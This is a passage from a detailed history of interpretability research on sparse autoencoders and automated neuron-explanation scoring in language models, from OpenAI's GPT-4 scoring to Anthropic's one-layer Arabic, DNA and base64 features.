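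The two groups were in contact from the start. Conjecture wrote its report in response to Anthropic's toy models and thanked Bricken for comments. When the report came out, Anthropic's researchers replied that they had recently been training similar autoencoders. By May 2023, Anthropic was using mean max cosine similarity, which it attributed to Sharkey and his colleagues. It also thanked them for their comments on its own work.

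In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that the interim reports had "independently investigated" sparse autoencoders, and credited Sharkey and his colleagues with focusing on the method while Anthropic was exploring it as one of several. (They mistakenly describe Conjecture's six-layer language model as having one layer.) But *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post from the team that Sharkey went on to supervise, says that both teams followed the interim report's lead, though the post's author didn't know how directly the report had influenced Anthropic.

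The two groups ran their experiments independently, writing their own code and training their own models, so when their results agree, each is useful evidence for the other. They developed the idea less independently, since both started from the same paper and exchanged comments early on. Neither invented the sparse autoencoder, which researchers had applied to word embeddings by 2018. Conjecture's main contribution was to show that a very simple version could recover known features, and to publish this before it had good results on a language model. Sharkey later estimated that the report had sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months.

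He then supervised the work that Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) first published in September 2023 as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained dictionaries on the Pythia models and compared them with neurons, a comparison that the April slides had left for later.

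## May to September 2023: scoring neurons and dictionary features by the same test

To compare dictionary features with neurons, researchers needed a measure of interpretability they could apply to hundreds of units. The blinded test of the SoLU models had taken three people one to two minutes per neuron. In May 2023, a team at OpenAI that was still working on neurons introduced a test that required less human effort.

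### Explain, simulate, score

On 9 May, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a method that uses GPT-4 to interpret the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 first sees passages on which a neuron fires strongly, with its activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "legal terms". A second copy of GPT-4 sees only this explanation and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions s and the true activations a:

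score = Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² )

The sums run over the tokens t of the test passages, and s̄ and ā are averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if they are useless.

Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random passages may contain no strong activations. The team therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, for which half the test passages strongly activate the neuron and the other half are random.

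In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe a more demanding test that the team used as a check. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how much this changes the model's output:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

D is the average divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities and those after the replacement. An explanation scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than always substituting the neuron's average activation. This score takes far more computation than the correlation, which the team found to be a reasonable substitute and mostly used instead.

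OpenAI scored all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 of them, less than one per cent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores were also lower in later layers and in larger models.

A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may respond to many unrelated things, or GPT-4 may have missed a simple pattern. The team did find that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

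The team also looked for directions that would score better than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the predictions, and repeated the process many times. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. This shows that explainable directions exist, but because the procedure optimised the score itself, a high score is weak evidence that the model uses those directions. A sparse autoencoder isn't trained on the score, so a high score for its features is better evidence.

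### Neurons that detect compound words together

Also in May 2023, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, starting with a property of text and searching for the neurons that detect it. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's activations whether the property is present. Their probes were sparse, meaning that each could use at most k neurons. With k = 1, a probe finds the single neuron that best detects the property. They tested more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all from Pythia, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI.

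The SoLU team had proposed that early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 compounds whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security". They looked for neurons that fired on the compound but not on other pairs containing only one of its words, and found many single neurons that separated the two almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those 20 examples would have missed nearly everything else it responds to.

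Such neurons can still identify a compound together. The researchers found three neurons in one layer that all fired on "social security". Each also fired on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other pair of tokens the researchers observed. Suppose each neuron fires at strength 1 on "social security" and on a set of other phrases that doesn't overlap with the other neurons' sets. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase.

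Compounds are well suited to superposition because only one two-token phrase can end at any given token, so their features never occur together. In the toy models, superposition caused errors mainly when features did occur together.

Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model. The example is much more direct evidence than the loss of accuracy in the SoLU models, because it identifies a particular feature and the polysemantic neurons that carry it. It doesn't show that later layers read the feature by adding up those three neurons, since a probe shows only that the information is available. They also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers tended to have large input weights and large negative biases. Toy models had led them to expect this combination where superposition is heavy.

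In the middle layers, however, the researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to a single kind of context, such as French text or Go code. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French by an average of 8 per cent in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest, and barely changed the error on other text.

The researchers warned that they couldn't prove any neuron monosemantic, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample. For example, a probe using one neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were on section headings, which rarely appeared in the random comparison text.

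### A dollar sign spread over 60 neurons

Sparse probes find only properties that someone has thought of and labelled, whereas dictionary learning needs no labels. In July 2023, Logan Smith's *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* applied dictionary learning to Pythia-70M, one of the models that had been probed. Smith trained his autoencoders on the 2,048 neurons of an MLP layer and, like Conjecture's team, used agreement between separately trained dictionaries as a sign of real features.

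Smith studied one feature in detail. It fires on the dollar sign that opens a mathematical formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. He looked at examples from the whole range of its activations, which the judges of the SoLU neurons had not done. Nearly all were LaTeX. The feature also fired on the dollar sign in "$100 billion tariff", but only at 0.14, compared with about 5 on a typical strong example. He then put every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, in front of the text "for all $". The tokens that lowered the activation most were related to money.

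Smith estimated that the dollar-sign feature was spread over about 60 neurons, although the count ranged from 3 to 80 or more depending on the cutoff he used. The feature was therefore a good example of something that dictionary learning could find and a list of neurons would miss. A second dictionary had mostly copied individual neurons, and Smith could not identify a meaning for a sample feature from it.

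But the example was hand-picked, with Wes Gurnee's help. Smith spent about two minutes each on the 70 features that best matched another dictionary, so the "600+" in his title seems to be based mainly on agreement between dictionaries. Most of the features that matched poorly were dead, and the rest tended to look more polysemantic. Smith later added that dictionaries trained on more data also contained meaningful features that the other dictionary lacked, so relying on agreement can miss real features.

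### The first scores for dictionary features

Later that summer, Hoagy Cunningham's *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023) applied OpenAI's test to dictionary features. He scored between 40 and 150 each of features, neurons and random directions in Pythia-70M. For an MLP layer, he used a dictionary of 2,048 features, the same as the number of neurons. On average, the features scored higher than the neurons or random directions.

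He also tried two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. ICA finds directions along which the activations look least like a bell curve. Neither can find more directions than the activations have dimensions. The first 30 or so PCA directions tended to be highly interpretable, but on average neither method's directions scored higher than the neurons.

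A feature's score can depend on how its explanation is worded. GPT-4 described one feature as firing on the dollar sign, and that explanation scored 0.38. But in one passage the feature fired at 5.5 on "£", 4.9 on "$" and 3.7 on "€", so "currency symbols" would probably have scored higher.

In the residual stream, dictionary features at first scored no better than single coordinates. This was odd, because the residual stream has no privileged basis and its coordinates should mean little. Cunningham traced the problem to the top-and-random score. Some coordinates stay high throughout a passage, for instance in text full of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values" then distinguishes the top passages from the random ones without predicting anything within them. These made-up activations show the effect:

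| | Top passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|
| True activations | 8, 6, 9, 7 | 1, 0, 2, 1 |
| Predicted activations | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The correlation over all eight tokens is 0.96, although the predictions don't indicate which tokens in either passage have the higher values. When Cunningham scored the top and random passages separately, the dictionary features beat all the alternatives on both.

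### Dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M

The September paper by Huben and colleagues extended these tests to every layer of Pythia-70M. They mainly studied the residual stream, which has 512 dimensions in this model and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. Their sparse autoencoder had tied weights, so it used the same direction to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. They expected the two directions to be nearly the same anyway, and tying them halved the memory needed. But with tied weights, the encoder can't reduce interference by tilting a detecting direction away from its neighbours, so it has to rely on the biases. Tying the weights did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but sometimes did on MLP layers.

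The dictionaries had between half and eight times as many features as the activation vectors had dimensions. The main comparison used twice as many features as dimensions, which is 1,024 features for Pythia-70M. Each autoencoder trained on 5 to 50 million of these vectors, and one run took less than an hour on a single graphics card.

For each method, the researchers scored 150 features per layer. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from five passages, and GPT-3.5 then predicted activations on five top-activating passages and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. They used GPT-3.5 for the predictions because OpenAI's public service didn't provide the GPT-4 probabilities that the scoring needs.

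In the early layers, the dictionary features scored far higher than single coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA, but the advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4, counting from 0, ICA did about as well, and in layer 5, the last layer, the dictionary was barely better than the alternatives. Huben and colleagues suggested that the autoencoders might work less well in later layers, or that late features might be harder to explain from the input because their main role is to affect the output, but the scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

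The researchers checked two other possible causes of the advantage. One was the mixture of top and random passages, which had misled Cunningham in July. With random passages alone, all the scores were much lower, but the dictionary features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. The other was the encoder's negative biases, which silence a feature unless its signal is strong. The team gave PCA and ICA a similar advantage by letting only a fixed number of their directions be active at once, but this effect explained only a small part of the gap. However, ICA had less data, about 4 million activation vectors, because it ran more slowly.

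The absolute scores were modest. The paper lists the first five features of one dictionary, in arbitrary order:

| GPT-4's explanation (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

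Their average is 0.31. The feature with the highest score has an explanation that already sounds polysemantic.

Outscoring the coordinates is also easier than it sounds, because they are coordinates of the residual stream and not MLP neurons. The September paper found that they scored no better than random directions. In July, Cunningham had found that they scored considerably better than random directions, possibly because he had not yet set their negative activations to zero.

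The MLP layers were a harder test, because their privileged basis gives individual neurons some chance of being meaningful. Many dictionary features scored higher than neurons there, but many others were dead. In dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the features were active enough to score, so there were fewer active features than neurons and the active set was not overcomplete. Results were better in early layers, and using separate encoder and decoder weights left fewer features dead. The researchers said they could not reliably learn overcomplete dictionaries for MLP layers.

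In the residual stream, larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, but dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions scored about as well. A high score is therefore not evidence that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

### Changing the name in a sentence

Scores describe what makes a feature fire, but don't show whether the model uses it. Huben and colleagues tested this in Pythia-410M with a task called indirect object identification. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran it on a second version in which another name, such as Vanessa, replaced Bob, and recorded the coefficients of the dictionary features. They then ran it on the original sentence and changed a chosen set of features F to their recorded values:

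x_new = x + Σⱼ∈F (f̄ⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ

Here fⱼ is feature j's coefficient on the original sentence, f̄ⱼ its coefficient on the altered one, and dⱼ its direction. The researchers made this change at every token, one layer at a time, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the altered sentence. An existing search algorithm ordered the feature changes so that each one usually brought the predictions closer.

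In layer 11, the sparse dictionaries needed fewer changes than PCA to get equally close, and the changes were smaller in total. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity. This is the paper's best evidence that its features affect the model's output, because it comes from the model's behavior rather than GPT-4's explanations.

PCA had one advantage, which is that changing all its components reproduces the altered activation exactly, whereas a dictionary changes only the part it can reconstruct. Even after every dictionary feature was changed, the predictions still differed somewhat, and the difference was larger for sparser dictionaries. The experiment also covered only one simple task. The researchers expected the result to hold for similar tasks, since the dictionary had not been trained for this one, but said that this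 needed further work.

### Apostrophes and closing brackets

The case studies covered individual features in Pythia-70M. One fired almost only on apostrophes, and its weaker activations were on other punctuation. Removing it from the residual stream mainly reduced the score for "s" as the next token, as expected of a feature that helps the model write "let's" or a possessive. Other features responded to the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". The coordinate that best matched the apostrophe feature also had many apostrophes among its strongest activations, but its weaker activations were mixed.

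Huben and colleagues found the apostrophe feature by running a sentence that ended in an apostrophe and looking at which features fired. The first feature was an oddity of the residual stream and the second responded to the apostrophe in names such as "O'Brien", so they chose the third. Their plots of activation by token also work only for features that fire on a few different tokens, so these examples can't show how common clean features are.

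*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* also traced the causes of a last-layer feature that predicts closing brackets. The researchers took 20 contexts in which it fired at more than half its maximum strength, removed each feature of the previous layer in turn, and kept those whose removal weakened the bracket feature most. Repeating this layer by layer gave a tree of features that contribute to a closing bracket. The example suggests that last-layer features can be meaningful even though they scored hardly better than the alternatives. An attempt to trace connections from the weights alone, without running the model on text, found nothing meaningful.

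The dictionaries also missed a lot of information that the model used for prediction. When the researchers replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Scoring features individually would not reveal this loss.

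The L1 penalty also had no obvious best setting. As the researchers varied it, reconstruction error and the number of active features traded off smoothly, with no sharp bend. They took this as some evidence that there may be no single correct way to divide activations into sparse features.

### How much a high score means

In the same month, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked OpenAI's best explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. OpenAI had reported "over 1,000" neurons that scored at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent of all the neurons, and drew 300 of these at random.

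For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neuron fired on 64 per cent of these. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that made the neuron fire, and only half of those fitted the explanation. One neuron was supposed to fire on days of the week, but it fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence and not on "Thursday" in another.

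This test was strict because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from strong activations. But an explanation has to cover weak activations too if people want to use it to predict when a neuron won't fire.

They also showed how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000" and "2001". The mistake affects the score only if a test passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, there is about half a per cent chance that any of the five random passages does. Explanations therefore rarely lose points for being too broad. This could affect dictionary features just as easily, since Huben and colleagues also used five top and five random passages.

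Explanations also did badly at predicting how neurons affect the model's output. Huang and colleagues took neuron activations from one input and inserted them into another. For example, inserting the activations for "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Choosing neurons by explanation score usually worked no better than choosing them at random, while choosing neurons that fired on the relevant words worked much better. They never found a task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect, which counts against neurons as units of analysis as well as against the explanations.

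This doesn't directly undermine the ranking in the September paper. If the test is equally noisy for every kind of direction, the averages can still show which kind is easier to explain. But the ranking would be misleading if the test favoured one kind for some other reason. Cunningham noticed in July that the features his dictionaries most agreed on tended to have simple meanings, such as the word "a". A method that finds many such features will probably score well even if it misses more complicated ones.

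Researchers kept using the test. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows the September paper's procedure step by step, including its use of GPT-3.5. Others have moved to tests that need less compute. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes two of them. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it decides whether the feature fires on individual tokens, using passages where the feature does fire. The same paper argues that most of the variation in automated scores comes from how researchers set up the test. If so, comparing OpenAI's 0.147 for neurons in GPT-2 XL with a score for features in Pythia would mean very little, though comparisons within one set-up would be safer.

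Explanation scores may be unreliable if the test passages give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) investigates structural shortcuts, which are regularities in the test data that could let a scorer do well without using the explanation. It also uses 105 published explanations of 49 features to test whether the explanation that scores best for a feature on stored snippets still scores best on ordinary stretches of text. If the best-scoring explanation often changes, the score depends partly on how researchers cut up the text.

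## October 2023: a dictionary for a one-layer transformer

Huben and colleagues could not reliably train overcomplete dictionaries for MLP layers. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published one for the only MLP layer of a very small language model. They wanted to show in detail, for at least one case, that a sparse autoencoder can find interpretable features that no single neuron represents.

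### Why one layer

The method of Anthropic's 2021 paper fails if a model has even one MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues described the one-layer transformer as in some sense the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". Their model had a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 ReLU neurons.

A small model probably has fewer features than a large one, so a dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover them all. Overtraining a small model also takes little compute. The researchers trained their transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a standard collection of text, because they thought such long training might give cleaner features, though they did not test this.

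The main advantage is that a feature's effect on the output is easy to calculate, as it was for neurons in the one-layer SoLU model. A dictionary feature with direction d and activation f adds

f · U V d

to the scores, where V holds the MLP layer's output weights and U turns the residual stream into token scores. This leaves out a rescaling by LayerNorm, which the researchers approximated. The product U V d contains one number for each token in the vocabulary, and they call these numbers the feature's logit weights. Doubling the activation doubles what the feature adds to every score.

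Bricken and colleagues acknowledged a drawback to this convenience. If everything after the MLP layer is nearly linear, the model is under unusually strong pressure to represent features as directions, and a deeper model may not be. They were somewhat reassured that Huben and colleagues had found interpretable directions in models with several layers.

To collect data for the autoencoders, they ran the model on 40 million passages and kept the activation vectors for 250 tokens from each. They trained on about 8 billion of these 10 billion vectors, using none more than once. Huben and colleagues had used at most 50 million. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. They focused on one with 4,096 features. They also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed, and learned a matching set of dictionaries for it.

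### Changes to the autoencoder

The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x′ = Df + c

and training minimises

L = |x − x′|²/n + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

Here n is the number of neurons and m is the number of dictionary features. As in Conjecture's version, every direction in D has length 1. But the penalty is now a sum over the features instead of an average, so enlarging the dictionary no longer weakens the penalty on each active feature.

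The vector c is new. The decoder adds it to every reconstruction, and the encoder subtracts it from every input, which is why Bricken and colleagues call it a pre-encoder bias. It starts at the geometric median of the data, a central point that outliers barely affect. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their average is well away from zero, and c can account for that average without using up any features. The researchers added the subtraction because their autoencoders failed on some toy problems without it. In principle it makes no difference to what the encoder can compute, since

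W(x − c) + b = Wx + (b − Wc)

and training could learn the second form directly. It can only make good solutions easier or harder to reach.

They also let the encoder and decoder have different weights, whereas Huben and colleagues had tied them. A small example (not from the paper) shows why this helps with similar features. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8. If the encoder uses the same directions, the first feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.8 for the second. With separate weights, the encoder can use (1, −1.33) to detect the first feature and (0, 1.67) to detect the second. Each encoder direction then gives a reading of 1 for its own feature at strength 1 and 0 for the other.

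Bricken and colleagues saw this in their trained autoencoders. Several features for base64 had similar decoder directions, but the angles between their encoder vectors were larger. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported that the median cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5 in his replication, compared with 0.6 in the example above.

### Reviving dead features

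Dead units receive no gradient that could make them fire again. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step training run, the researchers looked for units that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead unit, picking inputs with probability proportional to the square of their loss.

The dead unit's decoder direction became that input, scaled to length 1. Its encoder vector pointed the same way but had a fifth of the average length for live units, and its bias went back to zero. This made the unit fire weakly at first, on inputs like the one it came from, so that it would not disturb other units much. The procedure lowered the loss and increased the number of features that seemed interpretable, though it caused sudden jumps in the loss during training.

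Of the dictionary's 4,096 features, 168 still fired on none of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. Almost none of these extremely rare features were interpretable. Nanda also found a large group of them in his replication, and noticed that nearly all their encoder vectors pointed in the same direction, even in models trained from different random seeds.

In February 2024, Anthropic traced this to the pre-encoder bias. Features that never learned a useful direction increased the loss whenever they fired, so training kept pushing their activations down. It could do that by lowering the bias b or by using neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. After c is subtracted, these neurons give the encoder a nearly constant input, so suitable weights on them work like a second negative bias. All the failed features learned the same weights,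 so their shared direction was a by-product of training and gave no information about the language model.

### Choosing the settings without a reliable measure

Bricken and colleagues could not find a single metric for judging whether a dictionary was good. Measuring information did not work, because a run with hundreds of features active at once could score better than a sparser one simply by reconstructing more accurately. Instead they inspected the features, measured reconstruction error, tested changes to the method on toy data with known features, and plotted how often each feature fired. In a good run, many features fell outside the group that fired extremely rarely, and rarer features appeared as the dictionary grew.

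"Towards Monosemanticity" reports its changes to the method with intuitions and anecdotes, without rigorous experiments to separate their effects. This is reasonable for a method under development, but interpretable features are a less impressive result if researchers chose the settings partly because they made the features look interpretable. Tests of what the features do in the model are less vulnerable to this kind of selection.

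By April 2024, Anthropic had replaced much of this recipe. It dropped the pre-encoder bias and the resampling, and let decoder directions have any length. The penalty now multiplied each coefficient by the length of its direction, so lengthening a direction did not reduce the penalty. The encoder started as a copy of the decoder, and the penalty grew from zero over the first five per cent of training. With large dictionaries, the 2023 recipe had often produced many dead or nearly identical features. With the new recipe, fewer than one per cent of features were dead at the end of training.

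The L1 penalty was the next part to change. Anthropic's interpretability team reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread a clear benefit from switching to k-sparse autoencoders, and Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues later gave each unit a learned threshold. The encoder and decoder kept separate weights through both changes.

### The Arabic feature

The paper's most detailed case is a feature that fires on Arabic script, which is also used for Farsi and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues needed an independent way to recognise such text, so they scored each string s by

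log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

"Towards Monosemanticity" uses a log-likelihood ratio because features add linearly to token scores, so training can favour feature activations that track a log-likelihood. The score is easy to calculate for Arabic script because Arabic characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. For a string entirely in Arabic characters, Bayes' rule reduces the ratio to 1/P(Arabic script). Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, so the ratio would be about 770.

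The researchers first checked whether the feature fires only on Arabic script. Arabic made up 81 per cent of the tokens on which it was active, over 600 times its share of the data. The proportion was only 25 per cent when the feature was barely active, but 98 per cent above an activation of 5. Strong activations matter most because they change the token scores most, and Arabic accounts for most of the feature's total activation. Still, the SoLU neurons had turned out to be misleading at weak activations, and Bricken and colleagues conceded that their features might also be somewhat polysemantic there.

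They then asked whether the feature fires whenever Arabic script is present. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the detector's score. It consistently missed some tokens. In a random sample, it failed to fire five times on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another feature specific to Arabic script fired each time. It also usually failed to fire on the first half of characters that the tokenizer had split in two, where a third feature fired instead. Because the dictionary represents Arabic script with several features, somebody who monitored only the main one would miss part of the text.

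Next came the effect on the output. The feature's logit weights formed a large cluster around zero and a small one far to the right, which consisted mostly of Arabic characters and pieces of them. But such weights could overstate the effect. They might be too small to matter, or the feature might fire only where something else already ruled those tokens out. So the researchers also removed the feature while the model was running:

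x_new = x − f d

The model then predicted Arabic tokens less well, especially where the feature had been more active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. In a final test, the model received the numbers from 1 to 10 with the feature held at its highest observed value, and it continued in Arabic script instead of counting on.

The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on token scores, so Bricken and colleagues regarded these effects as independent confirmation. In a one-layer model, the confirmation is only partly independent, because a nearly linear map turns the activations into scores. A direction that often recurs in the activations is therefore also a change that the model often makes to its predictions. The experiments do show that the model uses the direction, which a list of activating passages could not show.

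*Towards Monosemanticity* checked that the Arabic feature was not simply a copy of a neuron by searching the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic. The search found one Arabic example, from a neuron whose other examples were 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The feature's direction had coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude were negative. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Someone studying the model one neuron at a time would almost certainly have missed the Arabic feature. Languages seldom appear together, so they can share neurons with little interference, like the compound words that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

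### A match in a second model, and noisy weights

The last test was whether the feature also appeared in the transformer trained from a different random seed. The closest feature in that model's dictionary also responded to Arabic script, and its activations correlated with the original's at 0.91. This feature was, if anything, more specific than the original at low activations.

The two features' logit weights agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.23. Both features strongly promoted Arabic tokens, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens were nearly unrelated. Bricken and colleagues suspected that these small effects were interference. The model would do better if they were zero, but it has to pass many features through a narrow residual stream and cannot set every weight separately.

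Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced this pattern in networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained two such networks from different seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference differed at random. This shows that interference could produce what the 2023 paper found, though they had looked for settings that gave a similar result and deliberately stopped training early.

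In 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* provided better evidence by measuring how individual weights affect the loss of a trained one-layer transformer. The token "IN" had its largest output weight on "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. One feature that responded to the ends of words in French and other European languages had its largest output weights on Arabic tokens, and those weights did nothing useful, but the largest weights of a Chinese feature did help. Feature weights were generally easier to interpret than neuron weights, but large ones could still be noise. The logit weights of the 2023 Arabic feature would therefore have been weak evidence without the removal and sampling experiments.

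### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

Bricken and colleagues put three other features through much the same tests.

| Feature | Correlation with detector | Neuron with the most similar activations | Correlation with match in second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Mixes non-English languages | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | DNA is a tiny share of what it responds to | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | Also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses | 0.85 |
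| Hebrew script | 0.55 | The same mixed-language neuron as for Arabic | 0.92 |

The DNA detector looked for long strings of A, T, C and G, and the feature often caught DNA that the detector missed. A space between two groups of letters made the detector fail, but the feature kept firing. The feature also fired on the "5'-" that often introduces a sequence, and removing the feature there made the model worse at predicting the DNA that followed. Of the sampled cases where only the feature fired, all but two were DNA.

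Base64 has by far the weakest correlation. The researchers attribute most of this to the detector, which classified any random-looking string of letters and digits as base64. For example, it flagged hexadecimal strings, which have a separate feature in the dictionary. The base64 feature also skips single digits, which another feature handles. The tokenizer normally merges adjacent digits into one token, so the token after a single digit is probably not another digit. Having a separate feature for digits lets the model use this when predicting the next token.

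These explanations are plausible, but the base64 feature's sensitivity is still unmeasured, because a correlation with a poor detector can't separate the detector's mistakes from the feature's. The Hebrew figure has a similar problem. The researchers suggested it was low partly because another feature fires on the token that begins most split Hebrew characters.

"Softmax Linear Units" had also reported a base64 neuron in a one-layer model with a different activation function, so the base64 feature seems to recur across activation functions as well as random seeds.

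### Four hand-picked cases

Bricken and colleagues said they had cherry-picked these features because they were easy to analyse. A few lines of code can recognise Hebrew or DNA. Most of the dictionary had to be assessed in other ways, because it contains features like one for text about fantasy games, which no such simple code can recognise.

Four cases are enough to show that such features exist. The Arabic feature alone refutes two objections that a sceptic could have raised before, that dictionary learning on an MLP layer only rediscovers the cleaner neurons or that it only finds patterns in the data that the model ignores. This feature is also much better tested than the dollar-sign feature Smith had found in July, because the researchers checked its effect on the output and found it again in a second model.

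The four cases are very weak evidence of how many of the other 4,092 features are as clean. They are also easy cases for superposition, because each is rare, easy to tell apart from ordinary English, and seldom present together with the others. The toy models stored features with the least interference under these same conditions. All four cases concern the characters on the page, and none requires the model to track what a text means. A feature for deception, which Elhage and colleagues had hoped to find one day, would be harder to recognise and much harder to check.

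The team published browsable pages for every feature in 90 dictionaries, so readers could look beyond the chosen examples. It also tested features drawn at random and found that the typical feature was easier to interpret than the typical neuron.

### Features that set each other off through the text

Bricken and colleagues also noticed that some groups of features seem to work in sequence. They compared these groups to finite-state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to rules. Features in the same layer can't feed into each other directly, but when a model generates text, one feature can make a token more likely, and that token, once written, can activate another feature at the next step.

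In the simplest case, a feature promotes tokens that make it fire again. The base64 feature, for example, promotes fragments such as "Qg" and "zA", and fires again if the model writes one of them. In variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature fires on the words in capitals and another on the underscores. The pair of features for Chinese is slightly more complicated, because the tokenizer gives each common character one token but splits rarer ones into two.

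| Token just written | What the active feature promotes |
|---|---|
| A complete character, or the second part of a split one | A complete character, or the first part of a split one |
| The first part of a split character | The second part of a split character |

The same feature activates on a complete character and on the second part of a split one, because the same tokens can follow both. Dictionary learning produced this grouping without any information about how the tokenizer works.

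Longer chains can produce formatted text. Four features together can generate HTML such as an opening "div" tag, a new line, two tabs and a "span" tag. Another group produces lines from internet chat logs, with a user name in angle brackets followed by a remark about the Linux system Ubuntu. In one of the larger dictionaries, each feature in a series responds to one point in the legal phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE" and promotes the next token. Many open-source software licences contain this phrase, and the model appears to have memorised it, which is surprising for a layer of 512 neurons.

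The comparison with automata is loose. In a real automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine what follows, whereas the attention layer lets each feature depend on much earlier text. Most of the simple chains also come from the smallest dictionary, which has only 512 features and so is not overcomplete. In larger dictionaries, each feature splits into more specific ones and the diagram becomes far more complicated. Even the small HTML system leaves out what happens after the model writes "href", the start of a link. The researchers gave examples of text the chains might generate but did not measure how much of the model's output follows them.

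Bricken and colleagues distinguished these chains from circuits, in which training shapes the parts of a network to work together. Their model had learned only to predict text that people had already written, and its features fit together because HTML tags and Chinese characters follow regular patterns. They suggested that a model trained by reinforcement learning, which generates text and is rewarded for the results, might develop features that cooperate through the words it writes.

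## How interpretable, reproducible and complete the one-layer features were

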